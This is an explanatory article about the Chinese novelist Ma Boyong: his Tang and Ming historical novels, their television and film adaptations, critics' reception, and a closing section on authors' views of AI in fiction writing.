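The 48-episode adaptation ran on the streaming site Youku from 27 June to 12 August 2019. Cao Dun directed Lei Jiayin as Zhang Xiaojing and the pop star Jackson Yee as Li Bi. The crew spent seven months building the streets. The series reportedly cost 600 million yuan, and Youku paid more than 500 million (about $71 million) for exclusive distribution rights, according to Caixin's *Alibaba-Backed Streaming Site’s Period Drama Gamble Pays Off* (2019). The producer Lin Ning told Caixin that Youku had made a profit on the series, but Youku's spokesman would not confirm this.

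The series kept the novel's hour-by-hour structure, giving two episodes to each hour. It also changed the names of several historical people. The chief minister Li Linfu became Lin Jiulang, the poet He Zhizhang became He Zhizheng, and Li Bi's given name was written with a different character that has the same sound. Such changes give scriptwriters more room, because they can't be accused of misrepresenting Li Linfu when the character is called Lin Jiulang. They also weaken the top layer of Ma's sandwich, which depends on the officials being real.

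The series scored 8.8 out of 10 on the review site Douban shortly after its debut, according to *YouTube, Amazon to Offer Youku’s ‘Longest Day’ Series*, an article on Alizila, the news site of Youku's owner, Alibaba. By the time the series ended, more than 250,000 people had rated it and the average was 8.4, which Caixin still counted among the year's highest scores for a domestic series. The later figure is better to cite because the first people to rate a series have usually been looking forward to it. On MyDramaList's *The Longest Day in Chang'an*, 1,615 mostly foreign viewers gave it 8.5.

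Reviewers mostly praised the series' visuals. SBS's *Hit drama ‘The Longest Day in Chang’an’ follows a tense 24 hours* (2020), written for the Australian broadcaster's viewers, singles out the research into clothing, make-up and architecture. At the Shanghai Television Festival, the series won for cinematography and art direction. It was also nominated for best series, director, actor and adapted screenplay, but did not win in those categories. It did win an outstanding series award at the Golden Eagles, one of China's main television prizes.

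The second season has apparently never come out. In 2019 Lin expected it in 2021, and in July 2025 贵阳日报 listed it as due that year. In June 2026 Sina's topic page for the series still carried news of television reruns of the first season. 新浪网's *2026优酷续作封神榜10部爆款未完待续,肖战《藏海传2》、龚俊《暗河传2》必追* (2026) lists ten sequels on Youku's 2026 slate without including it, but the list comes from an aggregator account, so the omission is weak evidence. The "season 1 and 2" that SBS offered in Australia were the original 48 episodes in two parts.

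### Modern ideas in Tang dress

Some readers found the plot devices too obvious. Yan Feng, a professor of Chinese at Fudan University who followed the serial, teased Ma on Weibo about the ticking clock and a plot that went "reversal, reversal, big reversal". He told 文汇报 that people tire sooner of faster, more exciting genres, but he thought Ma had varied the formula enough to make it feel new. The critic Li Guangyi noticed that Zhang and his assistant are the old policeman and the rookie found in any crime drama. More broadly, the 2023 新民周刊 article described Ma as moving the narrative frames of Western thrillers, films and games to ancient China and using a mass of historical detail to disguise the borrowing.

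Ma does not deny the borrowing. He told 新民晚报 that he likes to put modern ideas and storytelling methods into an ancient setting to see how they react, and that some of these transplants fail. He thinks others work because technology and social rules change but human nature does not, so readers find the result fresh but plausible. He also told 新民周刊 that a good historical story should be possible in only one dynasty. This one depends on the layout of Tang Chang'an, and the characters would not need to go to so much trouble in a river town south of the Yangtze.

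That is a good answer to the charge that the setting is only decoration, but it is less convincing as a defence of Zhang Xiaojing's motives. Zhang defends the city for the sake of the ordinary people he knows there, not for the emperor, and Ma compares him to today's police officers, firefighters and epidemic doctors. Zhang consistently acts on a respect for the worth of every individual, which Ma himself describes as the basis of modern thought. This makes him partly a product of the author's century, even though a Tang convict could have been fond of his neighbours. Ma more or less accepts this. He likes to cite the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce's remark that all history is contemporary history, and says that any novel, even a historical one, is about modernity.

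Ma is also relaxed about plain mistakes. After reading the novel, a student in Xi'an, the modern city on the site of Chang'an, spent four years exploring its every street and alley. Ma told Global Times' *Chinese writer Ma Boyong* (2025) that the student now knows the city better than he does and can point out the historical errors in his books. This delighted him, because he thinks of a novel as a window that readers should eventually climb through and leave behind.

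## The Lychees of Chang'an, the later novels and the screen adaptations

Ma wrote *The Lychees of Chang'an* (长安的荔枝) in 11 days. At about 70,000 Chinese characters, it is very short by his standards. The literary journal *Harvest* (收获) printed it in spring 2021, and it came out as a book in October 2022. More than 100,000 Douban users have given it an average rating of 8.5. *Harvest* has published much of China's serious fiction since 1957, so its publication there is better evidence than Ma's two essay prizes that the literary establishment accepted his novels.

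The idea came from a poem that Ma was teaching his son. In Du Mu's lines, a rider gallops up in a cloud of red dust and the imperial consort smiles, while nobody else knows that he is bringing lychees. The consort is Yang Guifei, the favourite of Emperor Xuanzong, and readers usually take the poem as an attack on the court's extravagance. Ma told 刘 and 方 that he started wondering about the rider instead. Somebody must have organised the delivery, and Ma wanted to know the budget, how many departments had to cooperate and how to word the emails, all of which he had dealt with in his own job.

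### Fresh fruit from Lingnan

The story begins in 755. Li Shande, a minor official in the bureau that looks after the imperial gardens, has just borrowed heavily to buy a house in Chang'an when he gets the job of fetching lychees from Lingnan, in the far south, for the consort's birthday. He accepts because he thinks the court wants lychees preserved in honey, but then discovers that somebody has pasted the word for "preserved" over the word for "fresh".

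A picked lychee changes colour in one day, smell in two and taste in three. Lingnan is about 5,000 li (2,600 kilometres) from the capital, and the journey normally takes more than 20 days. Li has 11 days, according to *马伯庸回应两京十五日争议* (澎湃新闻, 2026), a Shanghai news site's article on Ma's use of deadlines. Even a record-breaking ride would deliver rotten fruit unless Li also finds a way to make the lychees last several times longer than normal.

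Li finds a method by experiment. Su Liang, a Persian merchant, pays for the trials in return for official travel permits, which Li has no authority to sell. A-Tong, a young woman who grows lychees, teaches him about the fruit. Li sends out riders by several routes with lychees packed in different ways, and records how far each batch gets before it spoils. The early batches all fail, but he learns from them which stretches are slow and which packing keeps the fruit fresh for an extra day. In the end he moves the fruit on cut branches in earthen jars for the first part of the journey, which keeps it alive longer, and uses relays of fresh horses for the rest.

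Other officials give Li at least as much trouble as the distance does. The military commissioner of Lingnan, who fears that the emperor distrusts him, schemes against Li. A court eunuch, Yu Chao'en, tries to steal the method once it looks likely to work. Li gets past them only because the chancellor, Yang Guozhong, takes an interest and gives him the authority to requisition whatever he needs.

From then on Li has enough money and horses, because other people have to supply them. Yang does not intend to spend the treasury's money, so local officials extort the money from villages. Soldiers cut down trees in A-Tong's orchard to get the branches. Li finds one relay station deserted because the households that had to staff it have run away. When he finally adds up what people have lost for a few jars of fruit, he tells Yang to his face, which ends his career. He goes into exile in Lingnan with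 his family, which turns out to be lucky because rebels take Chang'an the following year.

Ma uses the countdown differently here than in *The Longest Day in Chang'an*. Zhang Xiaojing will save a city if he meets his deadline, whereas Li meets his and ruins people who had never heard of him. Most readers will have spent two hundred pages hoping his plan works, following the routes and the packing as closely as he does, and like him they will have tended to overlook the villagers.

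Chinese readers recognised their own workplaces. In 2023, 新民周刊 quoted one reader who found clashing interests, quarrels among managers, unavoidable rule-breaking and a client who kept changing the requirements. The reader could follow the situation without understanding the Tang job titles. Ma says people call him the Chinese writer with the strongest "smell of the office". He told 刘 and 方 that Chinese literature has plenty of gods, demons, scholars and beauties but very little about going to work. He had been an "ox and horse" himself, slang for an overworked employee, and thought he should speak for the others.

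The comparison is limited because someone with a bad manager can resign, and Li cannot. But it fits his position in the middle well. He is a victim of the people above him, but he also does a good job of making their whim feasible.

Ma may have been wrong to bring the lychees from Lingnan, or at least may have picked the less likely origin. An official of Chongqing's archaeology institute told 永川网 (2025) that scholars now mostly favour Fuling, in present-day Chongqing. One old geography gives the road from there to Chang'an as 2,240 li, less than half the distance from Lingnan. The official and the newspaper are both from Chongqing, so local pride may play a part, but the point about distance is sensible. According to 刘 and 方, Ma chose Lingnan partly because its heat and distance made the task as difficult as possible. This fits his rule of keeping large historical events and inventing small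 ones, if the source of the fruit counts as small.

### Canals, tax registers and jujubes

Ma had already written one novel about a journey with a deadline. *Fifteen Days Between Two Capitals* (July 2020) was based on a passage of about forty Chinese characters in the official history of the Ming. In 1425 the Hongxi emperor fell ill in Beijing and summoned his heir, Zhu Zhanji, from Nanjing. The next month the prince arrived and took the throne. The history contains almost nothing about the journey, apart from a mention elsewhere of an uncle's plan to ambush him. In the novel somebody blows up the prince's ship, and he has 15 days to travel 2,200 li up the Grand Canal.

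Ma calls the canal the real protagonist. He was living beside one of its Beijing branches when he wrote the book. He told 新民晚报 in 2020 that people have heard of the canal but don't know how boats set off, how much they carried, how they crossed dams and locks or what kind of society grew up around the work. He said he was not qualified to write a paper about it, so he wrapped it in a story. He also credited the historian Michael Szonyi's *The Art of Being Governed* with showing him how deeply a state policy could change ordinary people's lives.

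The main character is Wu Dingyuan, an invented Nanjing constable, rather than the prince. He travels with Yu Qian, a young official who really existed, and Su Jingxi, a doctor seeking revenge for a friend who died under the custom of killing an emperor's concubines when he died. Each of them has a private reason for getting the prince to Beijing, or for wishing him dead.

*The Great Ming Under the Microscope* (显微镜下的大明, 2019) is nonfiction about local disputes and the documents they left behind. In the best-known case, a man with a gift for arithmetic goes through old tax records and finds that his county alone has been paying a silk tax that six counties should have shared. Correcting this would be simple on paper, but it would cost the other five counties money, and the argument drags on for years. Ma has said of this kind of work that if you establish which way one drop of water flows,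 you know where the Yangtze is going. This is a good defence of studying small cases, although a single case can be unrepresentative.

He returned to the subject of office life in 2023 with *太白金星有点烦* ("The God of Venus Is a Little Annoyed"), a comic retelling of *Journey to the West*. Its hero is the heavenly bureaucrat who has to arrange the long series of ordeals that a monk survives on his way to fetch the Buddhist scriptures. In 2024 he followed it with *食南之徒*, a novel about food and diplomacy in the ancient southern kingdom of Nanyue. Ma told 石 and 岳 that the novel began with two wooden slips in a Guangzhou museum. The slips numbered the jujube trees in the royal garden and recorded a crop of more than 900 fruits, which puzzled him because jujubes come from the north. The book grew out of his research into the king who might have wanted them there.

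*桃花源没事儿* ("Nothing's the Matter in Peach Blossom Spring"), from 2025, is lighter still. 应 (2026) reported in *马伯庸《桃花源没事儿》为2025年海外馆藏数量最多中文图书* that 40 overseas libraries hold it, more than any other Chinese-language book of that year. The runner-up, by the much-honoured novelist Su Tong, was held by 30. These numbers are small, and libraries abroad buy Chinese fiction largely for Chinese readers, so they are better evidence of his popularity in the diaspora than of a breakthrough in translation.

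In July 2025 Ma told 贵阳日报 that he planned to slow down and make the events in his books "smaller and smaller". His novels had already been moving that way, from saving Chang'an to delivering lychees. A year later he was signing copies of *秦二世必须死* ("The Second Emperor of Qin Must Die"), a 600,000-character novel about seven assassins and the collapse of an empire, at the national book fair in Hangzhou. *书博会畅销IP新书人气火爆 马伯庸新书签售会 排长龙绕了好几圈* (潘, 2026) reports that the queue went round the hall three or four times. It also lists among Ma's honours the Junma Award, the national prize for writers from China's ethnic minorities. Ma is Manchu.

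Ma's next book, *楚弓计划* ("The Chu Bow Plan"), is closer to what he had promised. It is about 200,000 characters long and due at the end of 2026, according to *马伯庸现身南国书香节* (南方Plus, 2026). It draws on the scholar Wu Zhen's research into Zheng Zhenduo, a writer and collector who stayed in Shanghai during the war with Japan. With a small secret society, Zheng bought up rare books before they could be destroyed or leave the country. The title comes from an old story in which a king of Chu loses his bow and tells his men not to look for it, since another man of Chu will pick it up. Ma says he likes to base a novel on a real event because it makes him feel secure.

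### What an adapter may change

Film and television companies have taken up most of these books. The main screen adaptations since 2018 are:

| Work | Form | Year |
|---|---|---|
| *Secrets of the Three Kingdoms* (三国机密) | Series | 2018 |
| *Antique Bureau* | Series | 2018 |
| *The Longest Day in Chang'an* | Series | 2019 |
| *Antique Bureau* | Film | 2021 |
| *Luoyang* (风起洛阳) | Series | 2021 |
| *The Wind from Longxi* | Series | 2022 |
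| *The Great Ming Under the Microscope* (the silk tax case) | Series | 2023 |
| *The Lychees of Chang'an* | Series | 2025 |
| *The Lychees of Chang'an* | Film | 2025 |
| *Fifteen Days Between Two Capitals* | Series | 2026 |

Ma wrote the script for the silk tax series himself, and it was his first. Otherwise he has been unusually relaxed about how others adapt his work. He told 石 and 岳 in June 2024, while the lychee adaptations were in production, that he asked only for something good to watch. He said the adapters should work out whether people liked the book for its prose, characters, plot or world, keep that, and change the rest as they pleased without worrying about upsetting him. He added that nobody could turn a book of 70,000 Chinese characters into a television series without changing a great deal.

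Three versions of *The Lychees of Chang'an* then appeared within two months. A stage play opened in Shanghai on 22 May 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *'The Litchi Road' hits theatres in adaptation* (2025). The series began on CCTV-8 and Tencent Video on 7 June. Cao Dun directed it and Lei Jiayin played the lead, as they had in *The Longest Day in Chang'an*. To fill 35 episodes, the writers gave Li a brother-in-law who is not in the book, played by the comedian Yue Yunpeng, and sent him to Lingnan on a political errand of his own. This subplot adds intrigue and jokes, but it regularly takes the audience away from Li and his lychees, which weakens the tension of his race against time.

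The film, which opened on 18 July, is closer to the book in scale. Its director, Dong Chengpeng, known as Dapeng, also plays Li. He started as an online presenter and made his name with a superhero parody. Sino-Cinema's *The Lychee Road (2025)* calls this his most ambitious film as a director. His film keeps the novel's merchant's money, the orchard and the self-interested rescue by the chancellor, Yang Guozhong, played by the Hong Kong star Andy Lau. Ma has a small part as an official in a red robe.

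The film's shorter deadline is hard to defend. According to China Daily, it gives Li five days instead of the book's 11. Over 2,600 kilometres, that raises the required pace from about 240 kilometres a day to 520. The slower pace is just about believable for relays of the best horses, and much of the pleasure of reading the book comes from checking Li's calculations. Few viewers will work out the daily distance, however, and the shorter deadline doesn't seem to have bothered audiences.

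China Daily reported that the film took 200 million yuan by the end of its first weekend, and analysts at Maoyan expected a total of more than 660 million yuan, about $92 million. The Numbers' *China Box Office for The Lychee Road (长安的荔枝) (2025)* puts the Chinese total at $86.5 million by late October. Australia and New Zealand together added less than $200,000. The World of Chinese's *China's summer box office rebounds slightly after rocky start* (2025) counts the film among several releases with glowing audience reviews and describes the novel as a political satire, which few of the Chinese articles about office life do. Foreign viewers rate the film 7.7 and the series 7.6 on MyDramaList's *Ma Bo Yong* page.

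*Fifteen Days Between Two Capitals* has been a harder test of Ma's advice. The 26-episode series began on CCTV-8 and iQiyi on 20 November 2026, with the popular actor Cheng Yi as the prince. Viewers admired the sets, which included a stretch of canal and more than twenty full-size grain boats, but were less happy with the plot. The writers had made the prince the central character and the constable his helper, but kept the lucky escapes that Ma had written for a story about the constable.

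*成毅被推上风口浪尖* (北晚在线, 2026) explains well why this matters, using a scene in which the heroes survive massed gunfire behind wooden planks. The audience would accept that an invented constable is hard to kill, but when a future emperor survives this way, people start to think about Ming firearms and how an heir to the throne would behave.

For many, the worst offence was the prince burning down the Yellow Register archive in Nanjing to shake off his pursuers. The archive held the empire's population and tax records on islands in a lake. *一枚炮弹飞了二十多个小时* (紫牛新闻, 2026) reports that the park on the site published an article about whether this could have happened. Guards patrolled the lake day and night, nobody could light a lamp or a stove near the registers, and the archive never had a fire in more than 260 years. Ma knows this history, since he wrote about the archive in an essay in *The Great Ming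 Under the Microscope*. His rule about large and small events doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on who decides whether destroying a state's tax records is a small event.

By Ma's own test, the adapters seem to have kept the wrong parts of *Fifteen Days*. They kept the deadline and the canal but dropped the constable's view of the throne, which was what many readers had liked. 知止斋主 (2026), in *缝隙与中心*, an essay on the business site Huxiu, makes this complaint and another about the novel. Ma is so good at the technical side, the critic argues, that he risks turning history into logistics and project management and misses how people at every level took their cut of the canal trade. The series makes this worse by replacing a rotten system with a few villains. The criticism has some force against *Fifteen Days* but much less against *The Lychees of Chang'an*, which presents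 the project plan as a disaster even though it succeeds.

### The author's fingerprint

Shi and Yue also asked Ma in June 2024 whether he worried that AI would learn his methods and replace him. He said he did not, describing AI as a kind of random combination that could certainly produce good things but had not grown up anywhere. He argued that a writer's experience determines which material he picks and how he uses it, leaving a "fingerprint" that readers can feel. In *Dream of the Red Chamber*, he said, they sense that Cao Xueqin's rich family had declined. He thought Luo Guanzhong, who wrote *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, must have been to war, and joked that the author of *Water Margin* had surely been a gangster, or the swindles would not be so convincing.

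Ma's own lychee novel supports him, since it plainly comes from someone who has sat through budget meetings. His other examples are weaker. Scholars know very little about the lives of Luo Guanzhong or whoever wrote *Water Margin*, so Ma is inferring their experience from the texts, and a reader could make the same inference from a text with no experience behind it. "Random" is also the wrong word. The science fiction writer Chen Qiufan, who wrote a story by steering away from each of the model DeepSeek's suggestions, objects to AI's predictability. *When literature meets AI* (Zhu, 2026) quotes him calling AI "an extremely powerful engine of mediocrity", because it offers the most probable next sentence.

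By 2026 Chinese novelists were using AI tools fairly openly. In June Hao Jingfang, who won a Hugo Award for "Folding Beijing", said that AI accounted for half of the writing in her new novel. After an uproar, *AI辅助写作，为何做得多说得少？* (刘远举, 2026) reports, she explained that she meant its share in some thirty steps such as research and outlining, and that she had written every line herself. 刘远举 thinks such an admission does little harm to writers of science fiction or suspense, whose readers come for the ideas, but would hurt a well-known historical novelist. Ma writes both suspense and historical novels. Publishers have become suspicious of all authors, and many editors now run new manuscripts through an AI detector before reading them, according to *AI出版时代，书籍的“人味儿”由谁定义？* (封面新闻, 2026).
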